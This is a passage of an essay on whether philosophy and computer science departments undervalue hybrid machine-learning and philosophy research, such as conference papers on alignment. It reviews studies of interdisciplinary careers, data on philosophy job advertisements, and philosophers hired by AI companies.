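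Successful hires don't show how much committees discount conference papers, because the same person could get the same job whether they count a paper in full, by half or not at all. Hiring announcements also leave out people who applied and failed, or who gave up conference papers to write journal articles. Individual rejections would be just as hard to interpret, since the candidate may have lost to someone better. A fairer test would ask hiring committee members to rank candidates whose CVs differed only in where one paper had appeared. The test could include both philosophers assessing NeurIPS papers and computer scientists assessing *Philosophical Studies* articles.

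The discount looks larger in philosophy than in computer science, judging by the written criteria alone. Some philosophy departments clearly favour philosophy journals, and others do not say what a proceedings paper is worth. Hamilton's criteria show that departments choose this approach and can change it by adding two words to a list.

### Agreements, assessment rules and prizes

A written agreement is the most practical protection for someone with a joint appointment. The University of Memphis's *Joint Appointments* requires departments to agree on hiring, mentoring and evaluation before they advertise the post. Columbia University's *Joint and Interdisciplinary Appointments* provides a template for the faculty member, chairs and deans to sign. At Saint Louis University, the parties settle the method of evaluation during the candidate's first year, but a careful candidate would want it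 settled earlier, because it is harder to bargain after moving to a new city for the job.

Northern Illinois University's *Joint Appointment Policy* adds that expectations for joint appointees must not exceed the overall requirements for other faculty. Departments therefore can't impose two full sets of requirements, but they can still disagree over what a NeurIPS paper is worth. The agreement needs to cover this explicitly, for instance by counting a main-track paper as one article and stating how position papers will count. Amato and colleagues recommend documenting how a department will judge someone whose field has different norms.

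People employed by a single department need that department to change. Like the CRA, the American Philosophical Association could issue a statement on conference papers, which philosophers could send to their deans. It would be slow to take effect, judging by the CRA, which was still explaining conferences to universities 26 years after its first memo.

National assessment rules can also reduce the importance of venues. In 2021, panels for Britain's Research Excellence Framework, which helps determine each university's research funding, were told to judge outputs without using journal rankings or impact factors. A philosophy panel would therefore have to read a NeurIPS paper instead of marking it down for its venue. But the exercise assesses universities, not job applicants, and a hiring committee that doubts the panel will rate NeurIPS papers highly can still prefer an applicant with journal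 articles.

Prizes help in the later stages of a case, because a dean who cannot judge an article on alignment can understand that the American Philosophical Association judged it outstanding. But few people win them, and some exclude the usual form of hybrid work. One of Creel's prizes, the Philosophy of Science Association's Ernest Nagel award, is only for single-authored essays in *Philosophy of Science*, so neither of her NeurIPS papers could have won it.

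## Whether missing credit limits careers

A philosophy committee can give a NeurIPS paper half the weight of a journal article and still hire its author if the other candidates are weaker. So committees could discount hybrid work without limiting many careers. Finding out whether the discount limits careers would require comparing what happens to people who do hybrid work with what would have happened to them if their publications had counted in full.

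### What "limits careers" could mean

Missing credit could keep people out of the hybrid role, slow their careers once they are in it, drive them out of research or the university, or push them towards safer topics. Showing each effect would require a different kind of evidence.

| Effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Fewer people enter | Students who want to do hybrid work choose another subject and give credit as the reason |
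| Those who enter advance more slowly | Hybrid researchers take longer to get a permanent post than colleagues whose work is equally good |
| They leave | More of them stop publishing or resign, especially around hiring and tenure decisions |
| They choose safer topics | The same person's papers become less hybrid before tenure and more hybrid afterwards |

Even then, something other than credit could be the cause. A philosopher who resigns to join an AI company may have expected to be denied tenure, or may prefer the company. Better evidence would come from a department that began counting proceedings papers as articles. If its junior philosophers then wrote more proceedings papers, credit would be the likely reason.

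Nobody seems to have collected such data on hybrid work in alignment. The best substitutes are large studies of scientists who cross fields.

### Fewer papers, more citations

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, examined 854 scientists at 52 American research centres with industry partners, and about 32,000 of their articles. They scored each article by the subjects of the journals it cited:

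score = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of references in subject i, and sᵢⱼ is how similar subjects i and j are, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every pairing of subjects, including each subject with itself. A paper that divides its references equally between two subjects scores 0.1 if their similarity is 0.8, as it might be for two branches of engineering. It scores 0.45 if their similarity is 0.1, which seems more likely for machine learning and philosophy.

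Scientists with higher scores published less but attracted more citations. A scientist at the 80th percentile published 24 articles and gained 297 citations, while a similar scientist at the 20th percentile published 26 and gained 253. Higher scorers' citations also varied more from paper to paper. Leahey and colleagues could not say whether the 44 extra citations make up for the two fewer articles, but a committee that judges by article count would rank the higher scorer lower.

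The researchers attribute most of the drop in output to the difficulty of interdisciplinary work. The drop was smaller for people who kept writing with the same co-authors. In a small survey covering 68 papers, interdisciplinary teams reported less clear communication, although the differences were only marginally significant. Scientists who wrote separate papers for different fields published more than average. Elliott Thornley took this approach to the shutdown problem, publishing the philosophy in one journal and the experiments in another.

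Leahey and colleagues found little sign that peer review was to blame. For 711 articles in two journals, time under review was unrelated to the interdisciplinarity score. Among working papers on arXiv, those later published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than the rest. But the 711 articles had all been accepted, and scientists may not post papers that they expect reviewers to dislike. Leahey (2017) drew the same conclusion in the final version of the study, *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*.

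Evidence from interviews is more mixed. Leahey's *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research* describes 18 scholars who had won fellowships to train in a new field. They complained about how hard the work was and how others evaluated it. One, who moved between political philosophy and mathematics, called it "a bit of a stretch of the brain". These scholars already had tenure, so they could take their time.

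### When biomedical researchers stop publishing

Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, followed 154,021 people who earned biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They measured how much of each person's early work cited papers from outside its main discipline, and treated a career as over after five years without a publication.

Half of the most interdisciplinary 1 per cent of researchers had stopped publishing by year eight, while it took more than twenty years for half of those in the middle of the range to stop. Poor work does not seem to explain this, since interdisciplinary papers were less likely than others to be among the least cited.

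Researchers who have held a postdoc come up for tenure at around the eight-year mark, and Berkes and colleagues suggest that committees favoring work in their own discipline may be part of the reason interdisciplinary researchers stop publishing around then. However, they did not observe tenure decisions, and their data would not distinguish a biologist who took a job at a drug company from one whom a university had turned down. The least interdisciplinary quarter of researchers also stopped publishing early, which cannot be explained by committees undervaluing work outside their discipline.

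Their evidence on topics is more suggestive. People who started out more interdisciplinary than average moved towards a single discipline, mostly in the first few years after the doctorate, while those who started out less interdisciplinary broadened over their careers. Both patterns remained after Berkes and colleagues accounted for people who had dropped out. Researchers may have been avoiding risk until they had secure jobs, but they could also have drifted towards more ordinary work by chance as they left their dissertation topics.

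Philosophers could take this as advice to establish themselves in one field and cross over later, as Seth Lazar did, but those who cross over late may do the work less well. In the biomedical data, researchers who started within one discipline gained less from interdisciplinary papers than those who crossed fields from the beginning. Students of interdisciplinary advisers also tended to do interdisciplinary work, even in papers they wrote without the adviser. When such advisers leave, fewer students may take up interdisciplinary work.

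### Top universities and Italian panels

Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, looked at where 32,977 people got their first tenure-track jobs in the United States. They used a score like Leahey's, from 0 to 1. In the social sciences, each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 10.5 per cent lower odds of a job at a university in the top 5 per cent. In three groups of natural sciences and engineering, the odds were between 11.2 and 13.1 per cent lower. Mathematics and computing showed no such pattern overall.

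The penalty fell mainly on people who stayed in the field of their doctorate and on graduates of top universities. Both groups faced it in mathematics and computing too. People who changed fields faced little or no penalty, so a philosopher applying to philosophy departments would risk a larger one than a philosopher applying elsewhere. The penalty also shrank as Zheng and colleagues widened their definition of a top university, so it may affect where people work more than whether they have a career. But everyone in the sample had found a tenure-track job, and people who found none may have suffered a much larger penalty.

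Interdisciplinary researchers whom top universities did hire went on to publish more than their colleagues. Hiring committees may have held them to a higher standard, so that only the best were hired. Rich universities may also help interdisciplinary researchers more than they help others.

The most direct evidence about committees comes from Italy, where academics need a national qualification before any university can appoint them as associate or full professors. *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 55,497 applications from the 2012 round, made to 174 panels that each covered one discipline. Panels were less likely to approve candidates whose work spanned several disciplines.

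The penalty was largest for the candidates with the strongest records. This counts against the common explanation that evaluators cannot tell how good interdisciplinary candidates are, since a strong record should reassure them. The penalty was also larger in small, distinctive disciplines and where the panel's members did work typical of their field. Fini and colleagues conclude that panels were protecting the boundaries of their disciplines from people capable of changing them.

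A kinder interpretation is that a panel must judge whether someone is qualified in its own discipline, and an outstanding record elsewhere doesn't settle that. A philosophy panel could admire an engineer's papers and still be right to reject the engineer. Under either interpretation, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to overcome the discount by doing better hybrid work.

### How much applies to machine learning and philosophy

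Learning a second field probably reduces researchers' output more than usual when the fields are philosophy and machine learning. Leahey and colleagues found that output fell only when the fields were far apart, and few pairs are further apart than these two. They also found almost no drop in fields where most people already cross boundaries, so the effect may shrink as more people learn to work across the two and can teach others.

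The size of the effects does not carry over to research spanning machine learning and philosophy. Philosophers publish so little that a new hire with four publications would lose only about a third of an article if output fell by 8 per cent, as in Leahey's comparison. Having a committee ignore one article would be a bigger loss. Careers in biomedicine also depend more on grants and laboratories than careers in philosophy do. And scores based on references miss much of what makes work hybrid, since a paper can cite only machine learning research and still need a philosopher to assess it.

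The Italian result seems most likely to apply to philosophy, which is a fairly small field that philosophers take care to distinguish from its neighbours. Computer science, by contrast, is large and has absorbed people from many fields.

### One philosophy job in six

*AI in the philosophy job market* (Lassiter, 2026) counted advertisements on PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy jobs in the English-speaking world. The share that mentioned AI or a related term rose from about 1 per cent in 2013 to 16 per cent in 2025. In every complete year since 2017, more of these jobs have been tenure-track than fixed-term.

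Lassiter estimates an uncertainty of 10 to 15 per cent for any one year. If this is a proportion of the estimate, the range for 2025 is roughly 14 to 18 per cent. About 11 per cent of the advertisements he counted probably have little to do with AI, and he estimates that he missed between 100 and 280 relevant ones over the whole period. These two errors partly cancel out, and neither is nearly large enough to explain the rise.

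Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads* (2026) puts AI's current share of philosophy job ads at more than 20 per cent, based on data for only part of 2026. *AI and the job market for philosophers* (Meyvis, 2026) points out that the share grew between 2023 and 2025 because there were fewer philosophy jobs overall, not because there were more jobs in AI. This is still encouraging for applicants, since the AI jobs remained while others disappeared.

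Demand on this scale can offset the lower weight that philosophy departments give to conference papers. When a department advertises for a philosopher of AI, many of the serious applicants will have such papers, so discounting them does little to change the ranking. The discount can matter more at tenure, when a candidate has to meet a requirement rather than outrank other applicants. Someone hired for work spanning both fields could be denied tenure six years later because too much of their record consists of that work.

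But many of the advertised jobs are not hybrid roles. Lassiter's search terms included robotics and neural networks, and a department can teach the ethics of AI without anyone who understands activations. One commenter on Lassiter's guest post at Daily Nous reported that a British department wanted to hire in the area because students were asking for a course. Another advised job-seekers to "throw a bone" to AI in a publication or two and return to their real interests once hired. Justin Weinberg, who edits the site, thinks much of the activity is the subject playing "catch-up" with fields such as bioethics. If so, demand may level off just as the people who trained for it start looking for jobs.

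A job advertisement doesn't show who was hired. A department might ask for expertise in AI and then hire an ethicist with three journal articles. Comparing the publications of the people hired with those of the other finalists would show whether conference papers hurt anyone's chances.

### Computer science departments

Philosophy departments name AI as a specialisation they want, but machine-learning researchers who turn to philosophy have no obvious equivalent. Nobody seems to have counted the computer science jobs that ask for philosophy, and there are probably very few. A researcher interested in model beliefs can apply as a specialist in interpretability or natural language processing, and do the philosophy alongside technical work.

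A researcher who produces enough technical papers can reasonably work on philosophy as well, but the department merely tolerates this work, and time spent on an argument about belief delays the next technical result. Zheng and colleagues found no overall penalty for interdisciplinary doctorates in mathematics and computing, but they did find one at top universities for people who stayed in their field. A machine-learning researcher applying to computer science departments would be in that group. The study did not include humanities departments.

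Academic demand seems to be higher for philosophers who learn machine learning than for machine-learning researchers who learn philosophy, even though philosophy departments have less welcoming publication rules. Machine-learning researchers have better alternatives outside the university.

### Philosophers at AI companies and non-profits

University committees matter less if people can do hybrid work elsewhere, and some of the best-known hybrid researchers do. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein, Amanda Askell and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic. Harvey Lederman, who wrote on introspection in language models, announced in July 2026 that he was joining Anthropic too. Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas are at Google DeepMind. Robert Long runs Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies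 the possible welfare of AI systems, and the philosopher Patrick Butlin also works there.

Levinstein's case is some evidence against the claim that missing credit limits careers. His critique of truth probes required expertise in both fields and took more than a year to appear in a journal, but it was still part of a record that led to a post at a leading AI company. Carlsmith's best-known report went four years without formal publication. Neither case shows what the employer valued, but slow or missing publication evidently did not prevent either appointment.

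There are few such posts. The New York Times reported that DeepMind and Anthropic each have at least six philosophers, according to the Ukrainian outlet Focus. A single open job in a philosophy department can attract many times that number of applicants. The Week reports Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" to help design rules for ChatGPT. The Daily Nous list names nobody currently working there, so most of them were presumably brief consultants. Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who does such consulting, says that he questions a model about moral dilemmas and reports on its reasoning, and that the programming is completely beyond him.

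Aaron Kagan, who has a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science and has worked at Google and Meta, argued in *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake* (July 2026) that press reports exaggerate the boom in hiring philosophers. Brian Leiter raised similar doubts in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (Leiter Reports, 2026). He rejected Luciano Floridi's description of philosophers as haemorrhaging from departments, because there are still far more people with philosophy doctorates than jobs. He also complained that nobody had produced actual hiring figures.

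The Washington Times examined claims that companies pay philosophy graduates $400,000. It quoted Bin Song, a philosophy professor who expects philosophy graduates to work with AI as lawyers and financial analysts, according to binsong.live's *Media Report on AI and Philosophy* (2026). The New York Times acknowledged that an ordinary philosophy degree is as hard to make money from as ever. Daily Nous' *NYT: "The Revenge of the Philosophy Major"* (2026) disputed this, though mainly on behalf of undergraduates.

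The sceptics are right that a dozen or two posts at the leading companies cannot support a profession, though they can change the prospects of the few people at the top of the field. The companies do better on the quality of their hires. In Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026), Peter Godfrey-Smith said they were hiring people who "probe the issues", not just people to handle publicity.

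### Conference papers and company jobs

Machine-learning researchers have far more company jobs to choose from. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) traced about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. The table shows where those with doctorates were working three years after graduation.

| | 2005 graduates | 2020 graduates |
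|---|---|---|
| Any academic job | 61% | 47% |
| Tenure-track job | 26% | 15% |
| One of six large technology companies | 5% | 11% |

The six companies are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. Each AI paper that someone published before finishing a doctorate was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of starting work at one of them, a relative increase of about 9 per cent. AI papers predicted these jobs better than they predicted academic ones. Papers in other areas of computer science followed the more traditional pattern of predicting academic jobs.

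Ambition could lead people both to write AI papers and to seek jobs at Google, so Miserocchi and colleagues also tested for a causal effect. They used data from ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted there between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar ratings, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Among students, acceptance helped men get jobs at these companies and women get tenure-track jobs.

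This result weakens the claim that machine-learning researchers' careers depend on tenure committees, since they can have good careers without ever facing one. But it also shows that companies evidently consider whether conferences have accepted a researcher's work. Someone who spends two years on conceptual work that no conference accepts may therefore lose company jobs as well as university ones.

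It is uncertain how far this applies to alignment. The six companies include DeepMind, through Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The ICLR papers were mostly technical, so a position paper may not have the same effect. Non-profits and government institutes, which do much of the alignment research, may also hire differently.

### What a company job costs

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that five years after joining one of the six companies, researchers were publishing about 57 per cent fewer papers than they would have on the tenure track, and 46 per cent fewer in AI. The estimates may overstate the drop, because people seem to publish unusually fast just before they move. But the number of highly cited AI papers from this group rose.

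Companies can also keep results confidential, which is not a risk for a forum post about a public model. Confidentiality is a particular problem for hybrid work because a philosopher's argument about a model often depends on details of its training. If the company will not release those details, outsiders cannot check the argument, and the author has less to show a future employer.

An employer's influence can be subtler. swissvox, in *Warum die grossen KI-Labore plötzlich Philosophen einstellen*, notes that philosophers who are free to direct their own work inside a company still answer to its investors, and that academics are growing suspicious of colleagues who leave. Journals would have to disclose these ties under the proposal in the open letter on conflicts of interest. A philosopher who returns to the job market after five years at a company may therefore have fewer articles, and readers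 may be more inclined to doubt them.

Some people return to academia after working in industry, as Pak-Hang Wong did, according to commenters on Daily Nous. Others work in both at once. Lederman planned to keep teaching at New York University while working at Anthropic, and David Kinney was a visiting researcher at Google while holding jobs at Yale and then at Washington University in St. Louis. Publishing seems to make it easier to return. In Miserocchi and colleagues' data, industry researchers who published in a given year were more likely to move to a university the next.

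### Rival explanations

Even if credit were not a problem, a shortage of skills would explain why so few people do hybrid work. David Chalmers says that demand for philosophers trained in AI exceeds supply, according to Focus. Leiter expects weak appointments because so few philosophers have the expertise. Meyvis is more hopeful because almost nobody in any field has that expertise, and philosophers have long worked on questions that others do not yet understand. A doctoral student in AI ethics commented on the Daily Nous list that most company jobs required programming experience that the student's training had not included.

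A skill shortage explains why few people enter the field much better than it explains why some of them fail. If few people have both skills and employers want them, those few should find work easily. Berkes and colleagues noticed the same puzzle in biomedicine, where interdisciplinary researchers have worse careers even though universities claim to want them. When people who have both skills still leave, their departure needs another explanation, such as their work being valued less or a better offer elsewhere.

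Philosophers may leave academia for higher pay rather than for lack of credit. Business Insider reported salaries of $250,000 to $400,000 for senior jobs in AI ethics, safety and governance, compared with a median of about $52,000 for philosophy graduates early in their careers, according to Afisha Daily. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets senior specialists against recent graduates, but the gap would still be large if the benchmark were an assistant professor's salary, which would be a better one. Lisa Miracchi Titus already had tenure at the University of Pennsylvania, so she did not leave for lack of it. She now works on AI policy at Meta.

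Lists of philosophers at AI companies include only those who were hired. Zheng and colleagues studied only people with tenure-track jobs, and Leahey and colleagues studied only scientists who had published. A student who gave up on hybrid work because a supervisor called it career suicide appears in none of these data. Leaving out such students would make the effect of missing credit look too small.

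Selection can also make the effect look too large. People drawn to unusual topics may care less about an academic career and leave more readily, whatever committees think of their papers. Leahey and colleagues ruled out part of this problem by comparing each scientist's output across years. Scientists published fewer papers in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so differences in talent or temperament between them do not explain the lower output. Nobody has made a similar comparison for credit.

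### Whether credit is the binding limit

Missing credit is the binding limit on hybrid careers if supplying it, with everything else unchanged, would lead many more people to take up hybrid work or stay in it. The case that it would starts with the small number of company posts, which means that most philosophers who want to do this work will need a university job. Evidence from the Italian panels suggests that university committees penalise strong candidates from the borders of a discipline the most. Biomedical researchers move to safer topics in the years when they most need a committee's approval, and the most interdisciplinary of them leave at about the time of a tenure review. The ICLR comparison shows that a single acceptance can change where someone works. Hybrid researchers who leave at this stage also never supervise the students who might have followed them into hybrid work.

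There are several reasons to doubt that missing credit limits careers. One in six philosophy job advertisements mentions AI, and a leading philosopher of mind says there are not enough trained people to meet the demand. Working across fields takes extra time even when reviewers treat the result fairly. Machine-learning researchers can leave for companies that pay more. Several of the people who have done the most influential hybrid work now hold enviable jobs. On this view, a new journal would give better credentials to the same few people, while a year of technical training for fifty philosophers would change the field.

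The case that missing credit limits careers is much weaker for machine-learning researchers than for philosophers. Machine-learning researchers have many possible employers, and their main risk in turning to philosophy is weakening the technical record those employers want. For philosophers, lacking skills probably matters most before they enter the field, and credit matters more afterwards, between the first job and tenure. Demand is high enough to get some of them hired, but it gives them little protection once a department starts counting articles.

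The organisers of the NeurIPS position track could use the ICLR design to test this, by comparing the jobs that philosophers hold five years after a narrow acceptance or a narrow rejection. The track accepted only 40 papers in its first year, and philosophers were a minority of the authors, so finding even a large effect would take several years of submissions.
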